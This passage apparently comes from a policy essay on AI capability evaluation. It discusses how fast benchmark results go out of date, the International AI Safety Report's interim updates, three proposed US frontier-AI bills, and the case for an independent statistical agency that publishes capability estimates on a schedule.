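Secret tests are the usual remedy, but in cybersecurity they are expensive. The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a harder benchmark built on serious, unpublished software vulnerabilities. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, told Axios that one such vulnerability can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that EquiStamp would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a set of 20 would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each vulnerability would be useful as a test only until its details became public.

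### Interim reports and pending bills

The International AI Safety Report, governments' main shared source of evidence, has run into the same delay. Backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, it first appeared in January 2025 as an annual review. Its chair and two lead writers soon decided that a yearly report could not keep up, and added shorter Key Updates. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models went from a new development to everyday tools within months. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 5% to 25% between the start of 2025 and the first update, and the longest time horizon grew from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August.

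The updates make the evidence more recent but don't estimate current capabilities. If the frontier time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows about tenfold between annual reports and threefold between six-monthly ones. Developers also didn't wait for the update before acting. Bengio and colleagues note that Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards as a precaution, much as Anthropic and OpenAI had done with their own models.

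On 16 September, the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders to ask for binding safety standards set by government and mandatory, independent evaluation of models before companies use them internally or release them (ARI, 2026). By early December, members of Congress had proposed three substantial bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

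| Bill | Who tests | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Tests before internal or external deployment; binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

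The SAFE AI Act is closest to what the campaigners asked for. Evaluators who already worked inside a company could start testing as soon as a model was ready, and the company could not cut the test short by limiting their access. An approval rule such as the MONITOR Act's would guarantee an assessment around the time of release. The result would then go out of date like any other, unless the regulator also required retests, as the EU's Code already does.

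Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. In 18 months, the frontier time horizon would grow 32-fold at METR's newest rate, or 14-fold at the rate AISI estimated for cyber in February. A capability level written into the law today would be badly out of date before it applied, so the draft sensibly leaves the details to CAISI, the government's testing body. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

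The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow. Enforcing that limit would require current, precise estimates. On Epoch's scale, the frontier recently gained about 3.5 points a quarter, and the estimate for a recent leading model has a standard deviation of about 2. If the errors in two such estimates are independent, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.8, so a regulator could hardly tell a normal quarter from one with no growth. A year's growth would be clear, but by then the developer might have been over the limit for months. The draft allows limits on inputs as an alternative, which a regulator could check much sooner.

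### What a statistical agency would add

Economists get their data from agencies that publish on a fixed schedule, researchers archive earlier versions of the data, and the people who compile GDP don't set interest rates. Nobody has tried this arrangement for AI capability, so we can only infer its likely benefits there.

A fixed publication schedule would probably help most. Developers now choose when to release a model and how long testers get beforehand, and competition gives them a reason to keep that time short. An agency could publish an estimate on the first of every month without delaying any launch. In a month without new tests, it could publish the drift-adjusted estimate with wider error bars, so officials would always have a recent figure. The agency would still need access to unreleased models, because otherwise its timely estimates would miss the strongest systems.

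Archiving vintages would take little work, and METR has already shown how to do it. It published both its original review of the February Risk Report and an updated one, and recommended the original because that review assessed the report as METR first received it. If every estimate were archived this way, anyone could later check what officials knew when they made a decision, as Orphanides did for the Federal Reserve.

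Independence would be harder to arrange. The BEA is part of the Commerce Department, but the Federal Reserve, which acts on the BEA's figures, is not. Under the SAFE AI Act, CAISI would test models and set limits on growth, and the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, could block models. Officials who had just approved a model might be reluctant to publish an estimate showing they were wrong, and officials who wanted more control might prefer a high estimate. Separating the estimators from the regulators would reduce both temptations.

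An agency might also get around the redactions. Statistical agencies collect confidential figures from companies and publish only totals, which protects each company's figures because thousands of companies contribute. There are only a few frontier developers, so each could subtract its own figures from the total and learn a good deal about the others. But the decision rule requires only one number, the chance that some model has crossed a threshold. An agency could publish that number without revealing how anyone trained the model, and let a parliamentary committee or another evaluator check the evidence in private.
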